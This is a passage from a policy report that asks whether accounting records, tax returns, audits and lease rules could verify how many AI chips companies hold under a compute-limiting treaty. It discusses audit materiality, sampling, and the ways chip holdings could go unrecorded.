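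Unlike with plutonium, a mismatch between the seller's figure and the buyer's is therefore not a warning sign. An analyst also can't easily correct for the discount because, according to Rajgopal, the market for used AI chips is thin and prices swing with shortages and gluts.

Storage is harder to detect than a sale because there is no buyer. Under American rules, equipment that is only temporarily idle counts as still in use and stays on the books. Equipment that managers have abandoned comes off the books, even if it still works and is kept in a warehouse. The treatment depends on what managers intend, so a company facing a cap on its chips would have a reason to describe spare ones as abandoned.

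Amazon's $920 million charge illustrates how little a published retirement reveals. If the charge was all depreciation and the equipment was on average halfway through its life, the equipment originally cost about $1.8 billion. The charge doesn't establish whether Amazon shredded, sold or kept it.

### What the new expense rule will add

In November 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, issued the standard ASU 2024-03. It requires companies to break down the main expense lines in their income statements into categories that include depreciation. Alphabet must comply from its annual report for 2027, due in early 2028, and in its quarterly reports from 2028 onward, though it may adopt the standard sooner.

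Alphabet already publishes its total depreciation, and from 2028 outsiders should also be able to see how much falls under each expense line. Alphabet's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for 2025 lists depreciation, primarily on technical infrastructure, as a main component of both cost of revenues and research and development. If research and development carried $8 billion of depreciation in a year, all of it on servers with a six-year life, those servers would have cost about $48 billion. The split would be the first audited indication of how much of Google's computing goes to research and how much to serving customers.

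The rule doesn't require companies to separate servers from buildings, or AI chips from other equipment. Rajgopal wants Meta to publish a table of its chip fleet that investors could audit, which would be much closer to a compute declaration.

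## What a fixed-asset register records and who can see it

A fixed-asset register is much closer to a compute declaration than the published totals are, but it lists purchases rather than chips. To turn it into a list of chips, a company also needs the inventory system its data-center staff use to track machines. Hyperscalers keep both the register and the inventory system private, though county tax offices, lenders and the US export-control agency receive similar data from some companies.

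### A register entry, field by field

Suppose a company buys a rack of four servers, each with eight H100s and each costing $328,000. Its register entry might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | Use for counting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Asset number | 4471902 | Usually matches a barcode on the equipment |
| Description | GPU rack, 4 servers, 8 × H100 each | The only field that identifies the chips |
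| Original cost | $1,312,000 | Adds up to the total in the property note |
| In-service date | March 1, 2025 | Rules out chip models released later |
| Location | Ashburn, Virginia, building 2 | Tells an inspector where to look |
| Useful life | 6 years | None |
| Accumulated depreciation, December 31, 2025 | $182,222 | Very little |
| Disposal date and sale price | Blank | Shows whether the rack has left |

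Of the register's fields, the description matters most to a verifier and least to an accountant. If the in-service date is wrong by a month, depreciation is wrong by $18,222, and someone may well correct it. Recording the wrong chip model changes no figure as long as the cost is right, so a company's accounts can be correct even if the register describes the hardware only as "server equipment" or by a supplier's part number.

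### One line may cover a server or a whole project

American accounting rules don't prescribe how much equipment makes up one asset. A company may list each server or rack on its own line, or it may enter a whole construction project as "data hall 3 fit-out, $400 million". A project line can include cooling and cabling, and a verifier who had only that line would have to estimate the number of chips by dividing dollars by an assumed price per chip. The invoices behind the entry would help, if the company still had them.

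The unit a register uses matters a lot for TPUs. Google builds TPU v7 chips into racks of 64 and can connect 9,216 of them as one system. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, a rack comes to about 147 H100-equivalents and a full system to about 21,000. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored hardware to 16 H100-equivalents, or about seven of these chips, so a single rack left off the register would be about nine times the limit. Google does not publish the unit its register uses.

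Counting lines can also give too high a number, because a company may enter a server on one line, its installation on another and a later memory upgrade on a third. Some chips may never get a line, because companies usually charge small purchases straight to expenses. A common cutoff in the United States is $5,000 per item, which a tax rule allows. A spare TPU v5e, at about $2,700, would fall below that cutoff, while a spare H100 would be well above it.

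### The inventory system that tracks the chips

Data-center staff track machines in a separate inventory system, because a fixed-asset register doesn't show which machine has failed or which slot it sits in. The inventory system records each machine's serial number, model, rack position and working state, but usually not its cost. Much of the data comes from the machines themselves, since a modern server can report its own serial number and those of many of its parts over the network.

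According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), cloud providers also log the types of accelerator they allocate, the chip-hours customers use and the power the equipment draws, because they need these records for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates the records as usable for monitoring now. Their main weakness is that each provider logs only its own fleet, so they miss chips that companies run on their own premises.

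Inspectors would probably rely more on the inventory system than on the register. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose that a company send its list of serial numbers, a map of its racks, and its shipping and receiving logs before a visit. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the rack-level inventory.

To link chips to their recorded cost, the company has to reconcile the register with its inventory system, usually by matching asset numbers or purchase orders. Suppose the register has 250 entries like the sample above for one site, which should represent 8,000 H100s, but the inventory system shows 7,952.

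| Step | H100s |
|---|---|
| Expected from the register | 8,000 |
| Rack sold last quarter, disposal never entered | − 32 |
| Chips removed for repair | − 24 |
| Server moved in from another site, register not updated | + 8 |
| Shown by the inventory system | 7,952 |

The totals differ by 48 chips, but the two systems disagree about 64, because the extra server offsets part of the shortfall. Comparing totals would therefore miss discrepancies that matching serial numbers would reveal. Neither system is correct about every chip. For example, the 24 chips under repair belong in the company's declaration because it still owns them, even though no data center is using them.

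The same problem would be far larger for chips that have never been switched on. A machine in a crate can't report its serial number, so staff have to scan it on arrival. A verifier would depend on warehouse records for any servers that Alphabet includes in its assets not yet in service.

### Physical counts and common mistakes

The register and the inventory system can agree and both be wrong, so someone has to walk through the building with a scanner to check them. The Securities Exchange Act requires listed American companies to have controls that compare their recorded assets with the actual ones "at reasonable intervals", and to act on any differences, but it doesn't define a reasonable interval. Some companies count everything once a year, and others count a few rooms at a time throughout the year.

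This comparison is company accounting's closest equivalent to the closing inventory at a nuclear plant, but the company's own staff count the assets and investigate the differences. The company's auditors may test some entries, but no outsider routinely receives the results.

Registers can be wrong in two ways. Some list assets that are gone, typically because a technician scrapped a server and nobody told the accountants. Others omit assets that are still in the building, because someone charged them to expenses, entered them at another site or removed them from the books while they still worked. Counters who start from the register and look for each item will discover which listed equipment is missing, but they won't find unlisted equipment unless they also start from the floor and look up each machine in the register. A treaty would need this second check most, and a company under a cap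 on its chips would have a reason to skip it.

### The Defense Department's property records

Property records can become very inaccurate, as they have at the US Defense Department. Auditors have declined to give an opinion on the department's accounts every year from its first full financial audit in 2018 through fiscal 2025. This result, called a disclaimer, means the auditors could not get enough evidence to judge the accounts as a whole. Weak property records are one of the long-standing reasons.

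The US military has lost parts and has also held parts that its records omitted. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than a million spare parts for the F-35 fighter, worth over $85 million, had been lost since 2018. The Defense Department relied on its contractors' records for the number and location of those parts, and the F-35 program office had reviewed less than 2 percent of the losses. In Jacksonville, Florida, the Navy found a warehouse holding about $126 million of aircraft parts that were not in its inventory system. Thomas Modly, then the Navy's under secretary, said the Navy had not known the warehouse existed.

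Google's records are unlikely to be this poor. The lost F-35 parts were worth about $85 each on average, and people look after a $25,000 chip more carefully. The hyperscalers also have decades of clean audit opinions, while the Defense Department has never had one. But the F-35 case is still a warning for AI, where one organization often holds equipment that another owns. The Jacksonville warehouse shows that a large store of equipment can be missing from its owner's records even when the owner isn't trying to hide it.

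### County tax offices

Virginia's counties tax business equipment, including computers, so companies send them a version of the register every year. The most important recipient is probably Loudoun County, a suburb of Washington where Google has data centers. The county claims the highest concentration of data centers in the world, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026).

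By March 1, companies must report all the equipment they had in Loudoun County on January 1. The county's *Business Tangible Personal Property Registration*, a form dated January 2019, requires an asset list with a description, purchase date and original cost for each item. Companies must also declare leased equipment and name its owner. Since 2026 they have had to total the cost of their data-center computer equipment by year of acquisition, for the latest year and the five before it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The cost includes shipping, installation and sales tax.

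For Google's equipment in Loudoun, the county should therefore receive the original cost of the computers alone, by year of purchase, which Alphabet's filings leave out. The year narrows down which chips they could be. For example, nothing bought in 2023 can be a TPU v7. But the category also covers ordinary servers, and the descriptions in the asset list are only as good as those in the company's own register.

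The county taxes a percentage of original cost that falls with age. The tax consultancy DMA gives the percentages for 2026:

| Year of purchase | Share of original cost taxed | Tax on a $1,312,000 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60% | $32,669 |
| 2024 | 45% | $24,502 |
| 2023 | 30% | $16,334 |
| 2022 | 15% | $8,167 |
| 2021 | 10% | $5,445 |
| 2020 or earlier | 5% | $2,722 |

The tax amounts use Loudoun's rate of $4.15 per $100 of taxable value, as reported in Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026). The percentage never falls to zero, so a company keeps paying tax on a rack until it takes the rack off its return, which gives it a reason to remove equipment it no longer has. Old machines also stay on the return after their net value in the accounts has reached zero. The form for Culpeper County, in another part of Virginia, explicitly includes fully depreciated computers. Computers in storage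 may be taxed too, because the tax in Loudoun covers equipment "used or available for use", according to Town of Middleburg's *Business Tangible Personal Property Tax*.

The tax also gives companies in Loudoun a modest motive to leave out equipment that is still there. This weakens the argument for relying on old records because companies had no reason to hide chips before a treaty existed. A company that left 1,000 new racks off its return would save about $33 million in the first year. It would also take a legal risk, since Virginia treats a willfully false return as a crime and the county can audit any filing. Loudoun has a strong reason to audit, because data centers pay 45 percent of its local taxes. Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, puts the expected revenue from them at $1.3 billion this year, though that figure may include tax on the buildings.

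Neighboring counties collect slightly different information. Prince William County (2026) requires a separate form for each business location, with an itemized list attached, which would let a verifier compare one building with one return. But the main form, Prince William County's *Return of Business Tangible Personal Property* (2024), records data center computers only as a cost for each year of purchase. Arlington County's *Business Tangible Personal Property Taxes* tells companies to report equipment they lease even if the owner reports it too. An official could check the owner's and the lessee's returns against each other, but adding them together would count the same servers twice.

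None of these returns is public. Under the Code of Virginia's *Secrecy of information; penalties*, a tax official who reveals information about a company's property commits a misdemeanor, and the ban still applies after the official leaves the job. Accountants who audit a county can see its returns, and the law has dozens of other exceptions, including some for student loans and cigarette stamps. No exception mentions treaty inspectors, so they would need a court order or a new law.

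Counties may publish statistics that don't identify a taxpayer. Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) puts tax revenue from data-center computer equipment at $218.1 million. At the county's rate of $4.15 per $100, the taxable value was about $5.3 billion. If that was half of the original cost on average, the equipment cost $10.5 billion when new. If it was a fifth, the equipment cost $26.3 billion. Those sums would buy 256,000 or 641,000 chips if spent entirely on H100 servers. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on the equipment's assumed age, and it doesn't account for equipment that isn't used for AI.

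Virginia also publishes statewide totals for the data centers it exempts from sales tax. Operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software in fiscal 2025, up from $21.7 billion a year earlier, according to the *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The total covers 56 operators, and the table doesn't separate software from hardware.

### Lenders

Some AI cloud companies borrow against their chips. CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023, with its H100s as security. A lender that may have to seize the equipment needs to know what it is and where it is, so these loans typically require the borrower to list the equipment, provide regular updates and allow inspections.

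Little of this information is public. American lenders register their claims on borrowers' assets in state databases that anyone can search, but the law allows them to describe the collateral as "all assets". Listed companies file important loan agreements with the SEC but can usually leave out the detailed schedules.

A company gains by overstating its equipment to a lender and understating it to the county that taxes it. If the lender's list and the tax return showed the same racks, they would therefore be better evidence together than either would be alone. This wouldn't work for Google, because Alphabet's bonds are a claim on the company in general and give bondholders no reason to ask for a list of TPUs.

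### The export-control agency

The Bureau of Industry and Security receives the closest existing equivalent to a compute declaration. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up the Data Center Validated End User program, which lets approved foreign data centers receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), these data centers must report twice a year, listing their current inventory of items received under the program, when the items arrived and who received them, and describing how the computing power is used. Companies that re-export chips to the data centers must report the quantity and value, which the agency can compare with the data centers' own reports.

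This report covers hardware rather than dollars, unlike a tax return. It is also more useful than the agency's ordinary records. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, license applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many are still there, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The program's guidelines were still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

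The agency publishes the names of the approved data centers but not their inventories. The program applies only to exports, so its reports omit most of the chips that a treaty would cover, such as TPUs that Google installs in Virginia.

Even a complete list of serial numbers needs physical verification, as the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro shows.

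## What a financial audit tests and what it can miss

A company's outside auditor can visit its data centers, read its invoices and check its cash balance with its bank. No treaty inspector has such access today, which is a good reason to want compute declarations backed by audited accounts. But auditors use their access to decide whether investors can rely on the dollar totals. Audits are fairly good at catching equipment a company claims but doesn't have, and much worse at catching equipment it has but doesn't mention.

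### How an auditor tests servers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the auditing standards for companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lists the claims that managers implicitly make when they publish accounts. These include existence, meaning that the recorded assets are real, and completeness, meaning that the company has recorded everything it should have. The rest concern value, ownership and presentation.

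An auditor who returns every year doesn't recheck every old server. According to the textbook *Audit Of Financial Statement Components*, the auditor of long-lived assets concentrates on the current year's transactions and relies on documents to verify additions and disposals. Alphabet's additions were about $96 billion in 2025, counting cash purchases and the increase in unpaid bills.

If the auditor selects the $1,312,000 rack of H100s from the sample register entry, they compare the entry with the supplier's invoice, the delivery record and the payment, then recalculate the depreciation. Someone on the audit team may also go to Ashburn and look for the barcode.

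The auditor also tests the company's internal controls. One control is matching invoices to orders and deliveries before payment. If this works reliably, the auditor can examine fewer invoices. Another is the company's own count of its equipment. The auditor can test this control by checking that the count took place and that staff followed up discrepancies, without recounting the servers.

Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, information from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than information from the company, and asking employees is never enough by itself. However, the PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, so a well-forged invoice could pass unless something else looked wrong.

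Auditors of listed companies must also identify the matters that required especially difficult judgment. Alphabet's audit report for 2025 lists one, possible losses from legal disputes. It doesn't list technical infrastructure, although that had cost more than $200 billion. Servers are relatively easy to audit because each has an invoice showing its price.

### Goods for sale get a stricter check

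Auditors have to check inventory more closely. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2510*, an auditor must ordinarily be present when a company counts its goods, and "tests of the accounting records alone will not be sufficient". A company with reliable running records can count in stages or by sampling, but the auditor must still make or observe some of the counts.

The PCAOB says these requirements are among the oldest in its standards. American auditors adopted the practice in 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $10 million of inventory that its auditors had checked only on paper.

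The PCAOB normally requires auditors to observe inventory counts, but it has no equivalent standard for property and equipment, so the auditor decides whether to inspect servers in person. This difference makes sense for investors, because inventory moves quickly and errors in it directly affect profit. For Google, it means the auditor must normally watch a count of the TPUs the company plans to sell, but has no such duty for the identical TPUs it keeps. Those it keeps would make up most of its compute declaration.

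### The argument from double-entry bookkeeping

The best argument that a listed company couldn't hide a large purchase of chips relies on double-entry bookkeeping, in which accountants record every transaction in two places. For example, 10,000 H100s in finished servers would cost about $410 million.

1. The company has to pay for the servers, so either its cash falls or its debts rise.
2. It can't leave the payment out of its books. Its recorded cash would then be $410 million higher than the amount in the bank, and auditors routinely ask banks to confirm balances.
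3. It therefore has to disguise the payment as something else. That takes a false entry on the other side of the ledger and false documents to support it.
4. The supplier has true documents. It recorded a sale of servers, and its own auditor may test that sale.
5. Executives who falsify the books risk prison. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company personally certify its annual and quarterly reports, and a willfully false certification carries up to 20 years.

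If all of this holds, a company hiding chips would have to record the purchase falsely twice, keep its employees and a supplier quiet, and find executives willing to risk prison for hardware the company can't admit to owning.

Small errors also carry legal risk. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert* explains that the SEC can act against a company for inaccurate books without proving that the error was large enough to matter to investors. An auditor who learns of such a violation must inform management, and must inform the SEC if management ignores it. Misrecording even two servers could therefore lead to legal trouble if someone discovers the error.

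This seems right as an argument against leaving the payment out altogether. It is hard to see how Alphabet could omit $410 million from its books without creating a mismatch with its bank balance.

### Where the money can go instead

Double-entry bookkeeping ensures that a payment for AI chips appears somewhere in the books, but nothing requires the company to record it as a payment for AI chips. The argument is therefore weak where it claims that the company has to disguise the payment.

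| How the company records the $410 million | Does cash match the bank? | Are the chips in the property note? | Are the published accounts wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No | No | Yes |
| As "server equipment" | Yes | Yes, but unidentified | No |
| As a research or operating expense | Yes | No | Usually |
| As a deposit paid to a supplier | Yes | No | Only once the chips arrive |
| As an investment in another company, which buys the chips | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

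Recording the chips as "server equipment" should worry a verifier most, because it involves no accounting fraud. A company with 100,000 H100s could declare 90,000 of them and tell the treaty body that the other $410 million of equipment stores video. Its cash, property total and depreciation would all be correct, so the auditor would have no reason to object. The executives would have lied to the treaty body but not to investors, so they would not face the liability for misleading investors that makes the double-entry argument persuasive.

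Recording the chips as an expense is usually incorrect because they last for years, but American rules require a company to expense equipment that it buys for one research project if the equipment has no other future use. An ordinary GPU nearly always has other uses, but an early TPU prototype might not. Alphabet spent $35.3 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, and $410 million would be about 1 percent of that.

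Deposits and investments are also so large that an outsider couldn't notice an extra $410 million in them. Alphabet's "other non-current assets" grew from $15.0 billion to $39.7 billion in the same six months, though nothing suggests that the growth was improper. Alphabet also spent $22.1 billion on securities that don't trade on public markets, mainly stakes in other companies. If one of those companies buys chips, they belong in that company's accounts, unless Alphabet controls the company in the accounting sense.

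### Auditors mainly look for assets that aren't there

Managers who cheat usually want profits and assets to look bigger. In 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary operating costs as long-lived assets, which made it look far more profitable than it was. Its internal auditors found the fraud, which its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. Property accounts can therefore be badly overstated even though auditors watch for overstatement.

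A company that hides chips by recording them as expenses understates its assets. If it expensed $410 million of chips at once instead of over six years, its pre-tax profit in the first full year would be about $342 million lower. Few executives want to report lower profit, and few investors would sue over it, but a treaty verifier worries about understated holdings.

In monetary-unit sampling, a method auditors use to choose which items to test, every recorded dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $40 million purchase is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $400,000 one. An asset that isn't in the books has no recorded dollars, so it cannot be selected.

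Auditors test whether the accounts are complete. They check payments made early in the new year to see whether the equipment arrived before the previous year ended, and they search repair expenses for purchases that should have been recorded as property. The first check matters at Alphabet, which has received tens of billions of dollars of equipment that it has not yet paid for. But both tests start from payments the company has recorded, and they would probably miss a cluster booked under a plausible heading.

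*Audit Of Financial Statement Components* recommends checking that the asset register is complete by physically verifying a sample of assets and tracing each one back to the register. A verifier would want auditors to do this, starting with the servers in the data hall, but the PCAOB doesn't specify that they should trace any servers this way, let alone how many. The test also only works in buildings that the auditor knows about.

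### How many chips fit under the threshold

Auditors don't design their work to find errors too small to matter to investors. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010, now AS 2105) takes its definition of materiality from the US Supreme Court. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changes the "total mix" of information. The auditor has to express this threshold as a specific dollar amount before planning the audit, taking the company's earnings into account.

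Alphabet's auditor doesn't publish that amount, and other auditors of American companies normally don't either. The study *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* obtained real figures only from inspection documents that the eight largest accounting firms had submitted to the PCAOB.

A rule of thumb gives a rough idea. In SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the agency's staff describe a common practice of treating errors below 5 percent as immaterial unless something egregious is going on. They accept 5 percent as a starting point but not as a substitute for judgment. Auditors of profitable companies often apply the percentage to pre-tax income. Alphabet's was $158.8 billion in 2025, the latest audited year, according to edgar.tools, a website that republishes company filings. The threshold would therefore be:

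0.05 × $158.8 billion = $7.94 billion

Dividing this by the cost per accelerator gives the number of chips. The H100 price below includes a share of the server's cost, while the TPU price covers only the chip module, so the TPU count is somewhat too high.

| Chip | Cost per chip | Chips worth $7.94 billion | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $41,000 | 194,000 | 194,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 185,000 | 462,000 |
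| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 662,000 | 1,522,000 |

Researchers who study verification worry about amounts of compute worth far less than the $7.94 billion threshold. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centers. The table below compares the threshold with that figure and others from the same literature.

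| Quantity | Why it matters | Approximate cost | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored sites | $0.5 million | 0.006% |
| 5,000 H100s | Could join other sites in a large training run | $205 million | 2.6% |
| 10,000 H100s | About the smallest AI facility that satellites reliably find | $410 million | 5.2% |
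| 625 small sites | Could together match the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B | $441 million | 5.6% |

Under the rule of thumb for materiality, Alphabet could misstate its assets by the cost of 38 clusters of 5,000 H100s each. If the error were in TPUs, it could equal about 30 percent of the total AI compute that Epoch AI estimates Google held at the end of 2025.

The actual threshold may well be lower. The PCAOB requires auditors to plan their tests of each account around a smaller amount, called tolerable misstatement, so that several undetected errors don't add up to a material one. Audit firms often set it at 50 to 75 percent of the overall figure. At 50 percent, Alphabet's would be $3.97 billion, still enough to buy about 97,000 H100s. Even a tenth of the rule-of-thumb figure would buy 19,000. The threshold is the size of error the auditor sets out to find, though an auditor may also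 find smaller errors by luck or through a test of controls.

The threshold also depends on profit, which has nothing to do with how dangerous a cluster is, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is fixed at 8 kg. Five percent of Alphabet's pre-tax income was $3.6 billion in 2022 and more than twice that in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $10.8 billion, because $135.7 billion of the company's $216.2 billion in pre-tax income came from outside its operations, mostly from gains on investments. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on equity securities, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). An auditor would probably exclude such gains and losses. Five percent of Alphabet's 2025 operating income, which leaves them out, is $6.5 billion, equivalent to about 157,000 H100s.

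Audits are least sensitive at hyperscalers, the companies with the most chips, because the materiality threshold rises with income. If a company's pre-tax income is below $4.1 billion, the threshold is less than the cost of 5,000 H100s. For a company that is losing money, auditors often use 0.5 to 1 percent of revenue instead of a share of income. CoreWeave's $5.1 billion of revenue would give a threshold of $26 million to $51 million, the cost of about 620 to 1,240 H100s.

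Inventory needs the same adjustment. Alphabet's inventory was $2.4 billion at the end of 2025, less than a third of the rule-of-thumb threshold, so the strict rule on counting may have had little effect on the TPUs it held for sale. Inventory had grown more than fivefold by September 2026, so the auditor will presumably want to watch the next count.

### How few invoices an auditor needs

The threshold determines how much the auditor checks. In monetary-unit sampling, if the auditor expects to find no errors, the required sample is roughly:

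n = ln β ÷ ln(1 − T/B)

Here B is the total value of the recorded purchases, T is the size of error the auditor wants to catch, and β is the chance that the sample misses it. The logic is the same as in the IAEA's formula for checking cans of plutonium, except that the auditor samples dollars instead of cans.

Alphabet's additions for 2025 were $96.2 billion. If the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of missing the error and T is $3.97 billion, the auditor needs to examine 72 purchases. At the same risk, the auditor would need to examine about 1,400 purchases to catch $205 million of false entries, the cost of 5,000 H100s, and about 440,000 to catch $656,000, the price of two eight-chip servers.

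Alphabet's auditor may well examine more than 72 purchases, or fewer if the controls are good. Auditors also pick out the largest items and anything that looks unusual, which this formula does not account for. Even so, a somewhat more diligent audit would not close the gap. All three figures apply only if the error is in the list of purchases. If the company has recorded the chips somewhere else, the auditor could check every entry on the list and learn nothing about them.

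### Small errors that break the law

The SEC staff's bulletin partly addresses this problem by listing circumstances in which an error below 5 percent can still be material, including when the error affects a company's compliance with regulatory requirements or conceals an unlawful transaction. If the United States wrote a cap on chips into its own law, misrecording 5,000 H100s to get around the cap could meet both descriptions. An auditor who discovered the entries couldn't then dismiss them just because they amounted to only 2.6 percent of the threshold.

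But the auditor would have to find them first, and the PCAOB's materiality standard says it "ordinarily is not practical" to design tests for errors that are material only because of their nature. Writing the cap into law would therefore raise the penalty for anyone an auditor happened to catch cheating, but it would do little to raise the chance of being caught.

It would also do nothing about a company whose accounts are accurate but whose declaration is false. The bulletin covers misstatements in financial statements, and the description "server equipment" is not a misstatement.

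### When the US government permits inaccurate books

The *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* amended the Securities Exchange Act to require companies to keep accurate books. It also added an exception for national security matters, section 13(b)(3). Under this exception, a person who cooperates with the head of a responsible federal agency has no duty or liability under the rules on books and internal controls if they act on a specific written directive that the agency head issued under presidential authority. The exception covers the requirement that companies compare their recorded assets with the real ones.

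The SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977) contains a draft of the exception and explains its purpose. Without it, companies working on secret defense projects might break the law by leaving details out of their books, or by making entries or telling their accountants things "designed to protect such information". The draft applied only as far as necessary to prevent the disclosure of classified information, a limit the enacted text doesn't contain.

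In another respect the enacted text is narrower, because it lifts only the duties on records and controls, while the draft also covered proposed rules against falsifying books and misleading accountants. The exception doesn't mention the ban on securities fraud or the requirement for an audit. A company with a directive could apparently keep inaccurate records, but it is less clear whether it could lawfully deceive its auditor about them.

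President George W. Bush delegated the president's part in this to the Director of National Intelligence in a May 2006 White House memorandum, *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority*. The White House declined to tell *BusinessWeek* whether any president had ever used the authority, according to Talking Biz News' *SEC filings may not be as good in disclosure* (2006). The magazine couldn't identify any company that had benefited. John Coffee, a securities-law professor at Columbia University, speculated that defense contractors might use the authority to hide secret work for the Pentagon or the CIA.

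A separate rule, *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, bars a company from putting classified information in anything it files with the SEC. The version for share offerings, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the company to get a written statement from the agency concerned and submit it to the SEC. Section 13(b)(3), by contrast, requires no notice to the SEC or to investors.

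Suppose China relied on Alphabet's accounts to check an American declaration. If Google were cheating on its own, the exception wouldn't protect it, because it would have no government directive. But if the US government wanted to hide a cluster in a Google data center, it could order the company to misdescribe the servers and release the executives from the duty to keep accurate books. The money would still have left the bank, and the supplier would still have a record of the sale. But the people who knew the truth would have a lawful reason to keep quiet, and the double-entry argument depends in large part on their fear of prosecution.

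A foreign government should probably treat American accounts as good evidence of whether a company is hiding chips on its own, but weak evidence of whether the American state is hiding them. The US government would need similar caution about audits of Chinese firms. Washington might not even need a directive to hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, since Google could truthfully record the hardware as servers in its accounts and leave it off the declaration.

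A directive has some safeguards. It must set out the specific facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency renews it. Every October the agency head must also send a summary of the matters covered to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate. Members of those committees could learn that a company's books were deliberately wrong, but they would have no obvious way to tell Beijing without breaking the law.

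## Chips owned by one company and used by another

A company's accounts cover the company itself and the entities it controls. Many AI developers use chips that belong to neither, because they rent from a cloud company or because a special-purpose vehicle owns the hardware. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate legal entity that investors set up to own and finance one project, such as a data center. Accountants assign chips to whoever controls them, which can depend on the wording of a contract. Nuclear operators avoid this problem because they account for material by its location, in material balance areas, regardless of who owns it.

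### Which entities a company must consolidate

A company that consolidates another entity adds all of that entity's assets and debts to its own. If it owns 51 percent of a subsidiary with 10,000 chips, its accounts include the cost of all 10,000. American rules settle the question in steps:

1. If the entity has enough equity of its own and its shareholders control it through their votes, the company with a majority of the votes normally consolidates it.
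2. If not, the entity is a variable interest entity (VIE), as special-purpose vehicles often are. Accountants then look for its primary beneficiary. This is the company that directs the activities with the most effect on the entity's economic performance, and that also stands to bear significant losses or receive significant benefits.
3. A company that fails either half of that test leaves the entity's assets out of its accounts. It reports only its own dealings with the entity, such as a stake, a loan or a lease.

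Alphabet has leases and guarantees with data center variable interest entities (VIEs). It doesn't consolidate these entities because, it says, it does not direct the activities that most affect their performance. Alphabet also held $94.1 billion of SpaceX shares on June 30, 2026, roughly 5 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.8 trillion (Fortune, 2026). Because the stake is so small, Alphabet's property note includes none of SpaceX's chips, even though SpaceX now supplies Google with computing power.

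### When a contract for computing power is a lease

A contract is a lease if it passes two tests:

1. There is an identified asset. The contract has to cover particular equipment, and the supplier must have no practical ability to swap it for other equipment to its own advantage.
2. The customer controls the use of that asset. It gets nearly all the benefit and decides how and for what purpose the equipment runs.

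A contract that fails either test is a service, so the customer records a regular expense and no asset. Ordinary cloud contracts fail the first test because the provider can move a customer's work to different servers whenever it likes. A contract for a dedicated cluster in a named building might pass both, even if its title is "cloud services agreement".

Accountants then classify the lease as a finance lease if it resembles a purchase, for example because it runs for most of the equipment's remaining life or the payments cover nearly all of the equipment's value. Otherwise it is an operating lease. A company can keep leases of a year or less off its balance sheet.

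| Type of contract | In the user's accounts | In the owner's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Finance lease | Equipment, often within property | Usually a sum due from the user, with no equipment |
| Operating lease | A right-of-use asset, separate from property | Equipment |
| Lease of a year or less | Usually only an expense | Equipment |
| Cloud service | Only an expense | Equipment |

On June 30, Alphabet's property and equipment included $7.9 billion of assets under finance leases, at cost. Its balance sheet listed $17.7 billion of operating lease assets on a separate line. Alphabet does not separate chips from buildings in either figure, and it describes its leases as primarily for data centers, land and offices.

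A right-of-use asset is also a poor basis for a chip count because its value starts from the payments the user owes, not the price of the equipment. A two-year operating lease at $8,000 a month on the $328,000 server with eight H100s would add at most $192,000 to the user's assets.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 percent of the venture that holds it, and Meta 20 percent. The venture's development costs were expected to be about $27 billion. Meta manages the construction and will lease the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed the investors part of the campus's value, up to a cap, for the first 16 years of operation.

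Meta doesn't consolidate the venture, a debatable choice because Meta oversees the construction, will be the only tenant and bears some of the loss if it leaves. The four-year term is short enough that the lease doesn't resemble a purchase, so Meta can treat it as an operating lease.

That dispute matters less to a verifier than to Meta's shareholders, because the $27 billion is for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and does not include servers. Meta will presumably buy the chips itself and record them in its own accounts under "servers and network assets", as it does elsewhere. If so, Meta will own, operate and use the chips, even though Blue Owl's funds own most of the building.

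The venture distorts estimates based on capex. Much of the building cost is outside Meta's accounts, so chips make up a larger share of its remaining capex, much as they do at Oracle. An analyst who kept using Meta's old ratio of chip spending to capex would undercount the chips.

### Colossus 2

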